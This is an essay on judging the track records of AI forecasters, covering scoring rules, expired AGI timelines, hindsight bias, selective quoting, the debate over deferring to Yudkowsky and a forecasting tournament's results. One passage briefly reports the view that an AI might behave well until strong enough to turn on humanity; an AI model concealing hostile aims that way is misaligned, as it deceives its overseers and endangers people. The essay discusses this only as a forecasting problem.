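More confident short timelines can fail badly within a few years. Someone who gave AGI a 90 per cent chance within five years would be 8.4 to 1 behind Gus if it hadn't arrived by then. Waiting can't do that to a long timeline, which only the arrival of AGI can refute. A third person, whose median is 200 years, gains on Gus while nothing happens, although only by 1.4 to 1 in ten years. If AGI came within five years, a sceptic who had given that a 1 per cent chance would be 16 to 1 behind Gus, who had given it 16 per cent. Until AGI arrives, people with short timelines will therefore have more public failures than people with long ones, and that difference alone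 is little evidence of who is better calibrated.

### Rare catastrophes

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere makes a related point about people who habitually predict no change. If a pandemic or some other large catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, one will occur every 50 years on average. Until then, the forecasters who say 2 per cent will have a worse record than those who say roughly zero.

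If the real risk of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, 82 per cent of decades will pass without one. At the end of such a decade, a forecaster who said 2 per cent every year has a Brier score of 0.0004, and one who said zero has a perfect score of 0. Ten quiet years are very weak evidence, favouring a forecast of 0.1 per cent over one of 2 per cent by only 1.2 to 1. A league table would still rank the forecaster who said zero first, without showing how weak the evidence is.

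The Brier score hardly corrects the ranking even when the catastrophe comes. If it comes in the fiftieth year, the squared errors add up to 0.98 for the person who always said 2 per cent and 1.00 for the person who always said zero. The logarithmic score penalises complacent forecasters much more heavily. Someone who had said 0.1 per cent every year would end up behind the 2 per cent forecaster by a likelihood ratio of 7.8 to 1, and someone who had said exactly zero would have an infinite loss.

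People can also make the opposite mistake of looking at forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that this makes it worthwhile to always predict calamity. In the fifty-year example, a forecaster who said 50 per cent every year would score better in the year of the catastrophe than one who gave the true risk, with 0.25 against 0.96. Over all fifty years the alarmist does worse, averaging 0.25 against about 0.02.

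The bias affects ordinary forecasts as well. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, prompting people to ask whether the forecast had predicted it. Even well-calibrated forecasts will look too low if people check them only on such days. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), specialists made this mistake in two recent comparisons of weather models, using only the forecasts issued for occasions when an extreme event occurred. A fair record also has to include the years without one.

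### Human extinction

A forecast of human extinction can never be scored as correct, because nobody would be left to score it. Suppose Hana gives human extinction by 2100 a 20 per cent chance and Ivan gives it 1 per cent. If people are still here in 2100, the outcome favours Ivan by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24 to 1. If they aren't, it favours Hana by 20 to 1. Anyone who checks the result will therefore find Ivan slightly ahead. Hana's figure may still be far too high, but the case for or against her has to rest on her arguments and her other predictions.

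The usual scoring rules also stop rewarding honesty here. A forecaster who expects her Brier score to count only if humanity survives gets the best score by putting the probability of extinction at zero, whatever she believes. Sempere describes a milder version of the problem. If a platform asks whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, forecasters have an incentive to say no, because a prize would be worth less to them if they were already unimaginably rich.

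Some people who expect disaster also expect few warning signs, because they think an AI may behave well until it is strong enough to turn on humanity. Sempere complains that such views are unfalsifiable until that moment unless the people who hold them also make predictions about nearer events. He thinks this was the lesson of conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published in late 2021, because they did not lead to a string of large bets. Forecasters could instead predict what another group will say about the risk in a year's time. Such predictions can be checked quickly, but they test how well forecasters predict opinions about the risk rather than the risk itself.

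### Conditions that never hold

Many predictions about AI take the form "if this happens, then that will". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts scenarios and plans as predictions of this kind. One of its examples is a claim from 1994 that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. Another is that researchers could build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. Neither claim can be proved wrong until somebody meets its condition, and people may disagree about whether anybody has.

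The conditions that matter most for AI risk are often ones that people are trying to prevent. Sempere notes that asking for the probability of a disaster may reveal a high risk, which leads people to reduce it. The question could ask for the probability if nobody takes any measures, but it can't resolve once somebody does. Suppose one forecaster says 60 per cent on that condition and another says 5. If a government steps in, neither forecast can be scored, and the disagreement remains unresolved. The AI Futures Project's newer timelines assume no government action to slow AI down, so they could become impossible to score for the same reason.

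The forecasts that do resolve are unlikely to be a fair sample. Governments have the least reason to act when a danger looks small, so forecasts of what will happen if they take no measures will mostly resolve in the safer cases. Forecasters who habitually give low figures will do well in those cases, but nobody will find out whether the high figures were right about the dangers that governments acted on.

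### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing even an unconditional forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose a disaster has a 40 per cent chance if nobody acts, and governments respond to warnings so that publishing a probability of p lowers the chance to 0.4 × (1 − p). A forecaster who publishes 40 per cent lowers it to 24 per cent. Over many such cases she would look alarmist, although she had estimated the original danger exactly. The only well-calibrated forecast would be about 28.6 per cent, because 0.4 × (1 − 0.286) ≈ 0.286. To reach it, she would have to predict how governments would respond to her forecast.

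A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The law held for so long partly because the semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its planning. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep pace with it.

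Forecasts of AGI may work in the same way. Sarma and colleagues suggest that optimistic forecasts may speed up development by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Warnings about AGI may also speed it up. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting many people interested in it, helping the AI company DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Sempere acknowledges that Altman may have meant this to hurt. But if the claim is even partly true and AGI arrives early, people who warned of it would get credit for predicting something they helped to cause.

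### AI timelines that have expired

Some AI timelines are old enough for their dates to have passed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had collected for the organisation that is now MIRI. They treated 95 of them as timelines for human-level AI. *AI timeline predictions*, a post about the same data, says this required interpretation, since very few of the 95 stated a probability and a date.

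Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which someone gave a 50 per cent chance, and used his judgement on phrases such as "within thirty years". The research group AI Impacts (2015) later re-edited the data and warned that this method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same. When the group interpreted the predictions itself, the median date moved from 2030 to between 2033 and 2037. The data also include Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, though he says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stands by it.

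The dates varied widely. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh later reported a standard deviation of 26 years, even after excluding predictions for years after 2100. The most common choice was a date 16 to 25 years ahead, given in 34 of the 95 predictions. A popular explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work sound relevant but won't embarrass them during their career. Another theory, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of that person's expected death.

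Forecasters who favored "twenty years" weren't necessarily protecting themselves, since Gus would honestly give that answer every year until AGI arrived. Still, the people who said it in the 1960s and those who said it in the 2000s can't all have been close to the truth.

By 2012 the dates of 15 predictions of human-level AI had passed, and all 15 had failed. Because human-level AI hadn't arrived, any prediction whose date had passed had to be a failure, and any that might still prove right was unresolved. The 15 failures also concern the same event, so they are much closer to one outcome than to 15 independent ones. They count against people who were confident of an early date, but they can't give a hit rate for AI timelines in general.

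Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Katja Grace, who later led the large surveys of AI researchers, noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. She worked out that they had misread a column about how people reached their predictions. One of its eight labels, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and outsiders who relied on experts. It applied to 62 predictions, exactly the number of supposed experts. Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

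Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Ten years later, Sarma and colleagues still cited the original finding as evidence about expert forecasts.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
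| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers tend to predict earlier dates than other AI researchers, though Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the median for predictions made since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among the others. This difference can't show which group knows more, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

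The collection isn't a fair sample of opinion either. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70 per cent of the individual predictions in one version came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the collection had links to that circle of futurists. People who volunteer a date in public may also differ from those who don't. When AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, by on the order of a decade.

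A 1972 survey covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Of these, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later. Grace (2015) observes in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer of fifty years was longer than in almost all later surveys. Most of the respondents don't fit the usual story that early researchers always promised AI in twenty years, though some researchers who spoke publicly do.

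By 2022, everyone who had said fifty years or less had been wrong. The 42 per cent who had said "more than 50 years" were right, but their answer fits an arrival in 2030 as well as one in 2500. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so even after half a century we can't tell from the survey whether they were well calibrated.

### The Dartmouth proposal

The field of AI began with a forecast. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months of 1956 trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought the group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer.

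Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge the proposal as a careful reader would have in 1955, and were impressed. The four organisers included the founder of information theory, Claude Shannon, and the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer. They had direct experience of what computers could do, broke the problem into parts and recognised several real difficulties. Computers already did calculations that only very able people could do, so there was little reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder for them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the forecast would have seemed the most reliable available, and that it was very wrong.

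Their main lesson is that familiar words such as "concept" hide much complexity, so experts who understand an idea informally may think they are close to programming it. They also fault the organisers for not saying how unsure they were. Their verdict is a little hard on the proposal, which promised only an advance on at least one problem and left "significant" undefined. It is fairer to apply it to what the organisers apparently expected, since machines took decades rather than summers to use language well.

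The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, did much better than the Dartmouth group. In 1965 he argued that the field's early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, and that the methods of the time would fail because language is ambiguous and context matters. Armstrong and colleagues admit that, by any reasonable standard, the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report half a century later and found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guesses that it would have persuaded him in 1965, but says he can't be confident because he already knew what happened next when he read it.

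## Remembered hits, forgotten misses and chosen examples

Muehlhauser had good reason to doubt his guess about how he would have judged Dreyfus in 1965. People who know how something turned out can't reliably reconstruct what they expected beforehand. The predictions they remember, repeat and collect are also a poor sample of all the predictions made, and this affects critics as much as admirers.

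### Hindsight bias

In 1972 President Nixon visited China and then the Soviet Union. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They didn't mention that there would be a second test. Between two weeks and several months later, they asked 119 of the students to recall their estimates, or to work out what they would have said. They then asked which outcomes the students believed had happened.

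About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three months or more. For events they thought hadn't happened, 57 per cent tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close enough to half that it could be chance.

On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, a student who had given a 20 per cent chance to an event that happened would remember giving it about 61 per cent. That error would improve the forecast's Brier score from 0.64 to 0.15. These figures are rough, because some points on the line are based on five or fewer answers.

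The students' original forecasts were fairly well calibrated, except that events they thought unlikely happened more often than they had forecast. The students reported that 10 per cent of the outcomes they had given no chance happened, as did 16 per cent of those they had given a 5 per cent chance. In the forecasts as they remembered them, hardly any event given less than a 30 per cent chance had happened. Someone who checked her calibration from memory would therefore overlook most of her big surprises.

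Later reviews confirm the bias but find it modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are similar. An effect of 0.39 means that if we picked at random one person who knows the outcome and one who doesn't, the first would rate the outcome as more likely about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.

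Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought the pattern of results reflected how people think rather than what they want to believe, so vanity doesn't seem to be the main cause. People also misremember how confident they were in themselves. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports an experiment in which 399 people's memory of their confidence before a task shifted towards how well they had done. Training made no significant difference to this shift.

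Hindsight also distorts how people judge other forecasters. A chapter on intelligence analysis from the CIA (1999) describes an experiment in which people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance. Others, who read the same account with the British victory added, put the chance at 57 per cent. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the result made little difference, and neither did warning them about the bias.

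The chapter concludes that analysts overestimate the quality of their judgements and their critics underestimate it. The same is probably true of people who make predictions about AI and their critics. A reader who knows that large neural networks succeeded will tend to judge someone who doubted them in 2008 too harshly, and may give too little credit to someone who didn't, because the outcome now seems obvious.

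The best remedy is a written forecast with a number in it. Yudkowsky himself gives this advice in *Hindsight bias*, and a few people, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, publish dated predictions and grade them every year. When no record exists, it may help to ask, as the CIA chapter suggests, whether the opposite outcome would have been a surprise.

### Which predictions people repeat

Written records don't help much if people quote only parts of them. Luu noticed that forecasters with poor records often picked out a few predictions that had come true, or that sounded vaguely like something true, and used them to promote their next predictions.

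Admirers do this too. Some credit Buckminster Fuller, the designer best known for the geodesic dome, with predicting Bitcoin. Luu checked the interview and found that Fuller had predicted an accounting system based on energy, in which wealth could only increase. Bitcoin uses a lot of energy but otherwise has little in common with that system. In the same interview, Fuller predicted that radio would transmit people.

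Kurzweil's figure of 86 per cent, from his own grading, spread in a similar way. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated it in an article and cited the Wikipedia list that Luu later graded at only 7 per cent. Kurzweil's failures are less memorable. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. When that hadn't happened by 2011, there was no event to report, and by 2016 he was predicting it for 2029.

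Selective repetition can make the same forecasting record look very good or very bad. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 predictions and 30 come true. If her admirers repeat half of the hits and one in twenty of the misses, their listeners hear of 15 hits and three or four misses, a success rate of about 81 per cent. If her critics do the reverse, their listeners hear of one or two hits and 35 misses, a success rate of about 4 per cent.

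How much an example proves therefore depends on how someone found it. Suppose a skilled forecaster's bold predictions come true 30 per cent of the time and an unskilled one's 10 per cent, and each has made 50. If we pick three of a forecaster's predictions at random, all three are 27 times as likely to have come true if the forecaster is skilled. But an admirer who searches all 50 for three hits will almost certainly find them if the forecaster is skilled, and will find them 89 per cent of the time if not, so this result is only 1.1 times as likely with a skilled forecaster. Three misses found by a hostile search would prove even less, because practically everyone who makes 50 bold predictions has at least three misses.

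### Lucky survivors

Success also affects which people we hear about. If 1,000 people each call five coin tosses, about 31 will get all five right, and some of them may believe they have a method. If all 1,000 call ten tosses, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one person will get them all right.

A perfect record is still evidence of skill. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people can predict the tosses 90 per cent of the time and the rest are guessing.

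| Record | Skilled people who have it | Guessers who have it | Share who are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 5.9 | 30.9 | 16% |
| 10 out of 10 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 78% |

A skilled forecaster is 19 times as likely as a guesser to get all five calls right, but there were so few skilled forecasters to begin with that most people with a perfect record are guessers. Requiring five more correct calls rules out nearly all the guessers, along with some of the skilled. It therefore helps a great deal to judge people on the predictions they make after they become famous, rather than the ones that made them famous.

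Yudkowsky has named two people who made correct bold predictions about AI: Demis Hassabis, who expected deep learning to work and expected to conquer Go with it, and Dario Amodei, who expected bigger language models to keep improving. Both now run leading AI companies, which is partly why people know what they predicted. Researchers who bet just as boldly on other methods seldom reached such positions, so we don't know how many there were.

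### Who makes predictions in public

People who expect something dramatic have more reason to say so. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor collected public predictions about 2025, and nine of the twelve she graded overestimated AI. Of the other three, one was partly correct, one from the sceptic Gary Marcus was correct, and Taylor's own was an underestimate.

Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample and warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think that AI will soon be impressive. The effect can be large even if people in general are unbiased. For example, if people's estimates of a year's progress are right on average, with a standard deviation of 30 per cent, and only those who overestimate by at least 30 per cent make their estimates public, the public estimates will be about 46 per cent too high on average.

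The nine people in Taylor's sample still overestimated progress, and their records should include that. But we can't tell from their errors whether AI researchers as a group expect too much, and the errors don't mean that progress was slow. One person predicted a score of 75 per cent by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The best model reached only 37.2 per cent, but leading models had scored under 10 per cent when the test came out in January 2025.

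Taylor prefers predictions about the near future because she can grade them sooner. This preference makes her reviews a more useful record, but it also favours people who expect little to change in any one year.

### How reviewers choose their samples

Luu tried to avoid picking favourites by taking names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. All those who could be scored had poor records. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Several others had been too vague to score or had written mostly about a future that hadn't arrived yet.

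Luu wanted to see what better forecasters did differently, and chose examples from memory. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50 per cent and the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent. Luu couldn't score the early leaders of Microsoft because their dates were too loose, but thought their general vision was uncannily accurate. Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions, taking the other side of bets he thought rash, so his 100 per cent and Kaku's 3 per cent come from questions of very different difficulty.

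Luu concludes that the accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes, while the others applied a few big ideas to everything. This agrees with Tetlock's work, which Luu avoided reading until the review was almost finished. But Luu chose the accurate group because they had done well, and admits that this could introduce biases. People who knew their subjects just as deeply but were wrong were unlikely to be included, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much deep knowledge helps.

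Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more positive in 2022, concluding that the record of futurists seemed fine. He drew on the research firm Arb Research's grading of old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He and Luu looked at different people, so they could both be right about their own samples. We can't learn much about futurists in general from either sample, because writers become famous for many reasons besides accuracy.

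A reader of Taylor's review suggested a program that would collect and grade every checkable prediction about AI that some 100 prominent commentators had casually made over a couple of years. That would prevent reviewers from picking examples, though someone would still have to choose the commentators.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Most of these problems came up in a dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's record. In April 2022 he published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote that humanity would probably not survive AI but should do all it could to improve its chances. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought many people were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who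 is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He gave six examples, and others replied to them in the comments.

| Example | Garfinkel's objection | A reply |
|---|---|---|
| By 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result | Neither happened | He was about 20 at most, and later disowned his early views |
| In 2001 he expected his own small team to build AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't | He called this a guess and gave a range of 2005 to 2020 |
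| In 2008 he expected a small team with little computing power to produce a sudden leap in AI | Progress has needed enormous computing power | The leap may still come |
| By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom from AI at around 50% | His arguments had important gaps | The arguments were sound, and 50% may have been too low |
| In 2016 he relied on theorems about how rational agents choose | They imply little about real AI systems | He may have meant a weaker and better argument |
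| He hasn't taken these misses into account | He still writes as if his record were very good | He has written at length about his early mistakes |

Garfinkel considered only the nanotechnology forecast and the 2001 forecast to be clear misses. He put the word "cherry-picked" in the heading above his examples, and said that a fuller review would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would eventually want to correct something in the post.

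After the discussion he explained how he had chosen the examples. A few years earlier he had read many old papers and mailing-list messages, and had come to think that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He wrote down the examples that came to mind, but then realised he couldn't show that these were Yudkowsky's main beliefs, so he dropped that claim and called the examples cherry-picked. He later said that he should have described this process in the post, and that the post did too little to support its conclusion about deference.

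The claim he dropped would have made a stronger case. A person has only a few beliefs important enough to build a career on, so a complete list would leave little room for selecting examples. Without such a list, readers know that Yudkowsky has made some serious errors but not how often he makes them. One critic also pointed out that both of the clear misses come from the same early stage of his career.

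Garfinkel defended selecting Yudkowsky's misses because Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. That is a fair reason to publish the misses. But hits chosen by one side and misses chosen by the other don't make a fair sample, since nobody knows how hard each side searched.

### Do views held at twenty count?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's school essays. When he was at school, Habryka himself believed that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. He argued that critics could quote the young Yudkowsky's opinions only because Yudkowsky had been honest enough to write them down.

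Garfinkel replied that few people of that age decide a new technology is about to kill everyone and then devote their working lives to preventing it. He thought the old belief was relevant because it resembled the current one, which is also that a new technology is very likely to cause disaster soon. Another commenter added that a failed prediction stays on people's record even if they later disown the opinion. Habryka agreed that the prediction had failed, but said we should trust people more if they have visibly learned from their errors.

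Garfinkel and Habryka also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had explained why his dates were wrong. Yudkowsky has written a series of essays about the mistakes of his youth. Garfinkel thought that in them he mostly explained why he took so long to see the danger of AI with the wrong goals, and said little about the dates. Habryka pointed to a later passage, which he read as Yudkowsky admitting that he had known nothing about cognitive biases or putting probability distributions on things.

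An old error is weaker evidence than a recent one, but it should still count. Suppose that half of all twenty-year-olds are overconfident, and that 80 per cent of the overconfident ones and 20 per cent of the rest would make an error of this kind. The error is then 4 to 1 evidence that Yudkowsky was overconfident at twenty. If there is an even chance that the trait lasted, and otherwise his habits today are unrelated to his habits then, the error is only about 1.9 to 1 evidence that he is overconfident now.

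One reader objected that failed predictions of extinction shouldn't count, since nobody would have been alive to see them succeed. Another replied with the example of a friend who is 99 per cent sure that a device in the room is a bomb, and who thinks that such a bomb would have an even chance of going off each minute. If ten minutes pass quietly, then by the friend's own figures the chance that it is a bomb has fallen to 9 per cent. The first reader conceded the point.

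People disagreed about which of the old predictions were bad. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that the most realistic date for AI to surpass humanity was 2020. One commenter listed this among his errors, while another thought it was a success because almost everyone else at the time would have dismissed the idea of AGI in the 2020s. The date was too early, but it may still have been better than what most of his contemporaries would have said. We would need their probabilities to find out, and few of them stated any.

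### Good ideas and good probabilities

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the whole method because in new fields "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that people with no embarrassing predictions have mostly avoided making big claims, often because they had no original ideas to make them about. A review that counts errors will favour people who say little. It will also favour people who have already averaged their opinion with everyone else's, and if others then defer to them, original thinkers gradually lose all influence.

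Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thinks the main reason to listen to somebody on such a large subject is to learn which ideas to take seriously, and he rates Yudkowsky among the best few thinkers in the world at identifying them. He also suspects that hindsight bias makes the early arguments about AI risk look easier to come up with than they were.

Garfinkel doesn't dispute that Yudkowsky is unusually original. He was asking whose probabilities deserve extra weight, and he thinks it matters a great deal whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5 per cent or 99 per cent. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave the example of work to prevent a deadly pandemic, which is of little use in the long run if AI kills everyone anyway. Someone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 95 per cent, which is one guess at Yudkowsky's view, should value such work at a twentieth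 of what it would otherwise be worth, while someone who puts it below 50 per cent should value it at more than half.

Ngo proposed correcting for the overconfidence and then giving Yudkowsky's general outlook a share of money and attention, without adopting his numbers. This is sensible advice for someone who funds many projects, but less helpful to someone choosing between two careers, because that choice may depend on how large the correction is.

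Several of Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that many more people now worry about AI than when he began. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that this should count heavily in his favour. Garfinkel replied by imagining someone who gives a 50 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invades Ukraine, other people raise their estimates, but only to figures much closer to zero. The first person had noticed something important but may still have been badly calibrated. Other people's agreement is also not an outcome that anyone can score a forecast against.

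Yudkowsky hasn't asked people to defer to him. Garfinkel acknowledges that Yudkowsky has often warned against deference and has explained his reasoning at great length so that readers can judge it for themselves.

### Who won the 2008 debate

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap. He described a small team that finds deep new insights, works on them in a basement for a while and creates an AI able to reprogram itself. Hanson expected more gradual progress, spread across many projects.

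Hanson had argued that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data. Garfinkel thinks events have supported Hanson, since recent progress has depended on huge amounts of both. But Garfinkel doesn't present Hanson as right about everything. Hanson didn't foresee deep learning either, and he praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

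Yudkowsky said in late 2021 that he had done better than Hanson. He pointed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and to its successor AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. He thought both programs had surprised people who shared Hanson's view, even if those people could later find some measure on which progress looked smooth. Gwern, who sides with Yudkowsky, notes that short and very general programs now do work that Hanson expected would require many specialised programs.

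Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has also bet against Yudkowsky on AI progress, gave both Yudkowsky and Hanson some credit. Habryka had cited him as a critic of Hanson, but Christiano corrected this. He said that the world looked more like Hanson's predictions about how gradual and widespread progress would be, but that Hanson's timelines looked bad.

| Point in dispute | What has happened so far | Whom it favours |
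|---|---|---|
| Importance of computing power and data | Leading systems need huge amounts of both | Hanson |
| One small team far ahead of everyone else | Large companies compete, often only months apart | Hanson |
| A few general methods or many specialised ones | General methods have replaced many specialised ones | Yudkowsky |
| How soon AI would become powerful | Sooner than Hanson expected | Yudkowsky |
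| Sudden or gradual progress | Surprising advances, but also long steady trends | Disputed |
| A sudden leap far beyond human ability | It hasn't happened | Unresolved |

People who care most about computing power will say Hanson won the debate, while those who care most about general methods will favor Yudkowsky. Both groups chose these points after seeing what happened, and neither debater had attached probabilities to them in 2008. Christiano observes that neither debater was at all concrete about how fast the change would be.

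Even a quotation from the debate can mislead. Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky thought it at least plausible for economic output to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel quotes the original passage in a footnote. There, Yudkowsky says that this "doesn't sound right" except at the very end of the process, after the AI has nanotechnology, and that it might take some years to get the AI to a critical point. The prediction is still extreme, as Garfinkel says, but a reader who saw only the short version would judge Yudkowsky on a bolder forecast than he made.

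## Whether short-term accuracy tells us whom to trust on the long term

Old quotations are poor evidence of how well someone forecasts. Scoring people's probabilities for events in the next few years gives better evidence, and many people hope it will also show whom to believe about AGI. The 2016 survey of AI researchers covered both human-level AI and smaller milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* pointed out that respondents expected many of the milestones within ten years, and that these would provide evidence of how reliable individual experts are. In 2020, a research agenda called *Forecasting AI Progress* (which shares its title with a later survey paper) still treated it as an open question whether people who are well calibrated over a few years remain so over longer periods.

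We can use short-term accuracy to decide whom to trust on the long term only if skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones, and if people who disagree about the long term differ in short-term skill. If the best short-term forecasters are spread evenly between two camps, their scores don't help us choose between the camps, however well the skill carries over.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

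The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some of them due within three years and others not until 2100. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the organisers reported the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

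AI progress surprised both groups, and the superforecasters more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
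| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast AI improves. If a system good enough for Olympiad gold was bound to do well on the other three tests, only the Olympiad result counts, and the ratio is 3.7 to 1. The experts had also given each of the four results less than a 50% chance.

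The superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. If the superforecasters generally expect technology to change slowly, that would explain why their errors were larger than the experts' on AI and smaller on climate technology.

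Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who applied the no-change rule to the year 2100 would predict no AGI and no catastrophe by then. Nobody would believe this just because the rule did well on 38 short-term questions, so a good short-term score isn't enough reason to trust someone's forecasts for 2100.

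The institute also compared people's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. A weak link could still exist, because even with all 169 participants a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly.

This result shows that accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views about long-term risk, so the scores would not favour either side of the argument even if short-term skill carried over perfectly. It doesn't show that the skill fails to carry over, since nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

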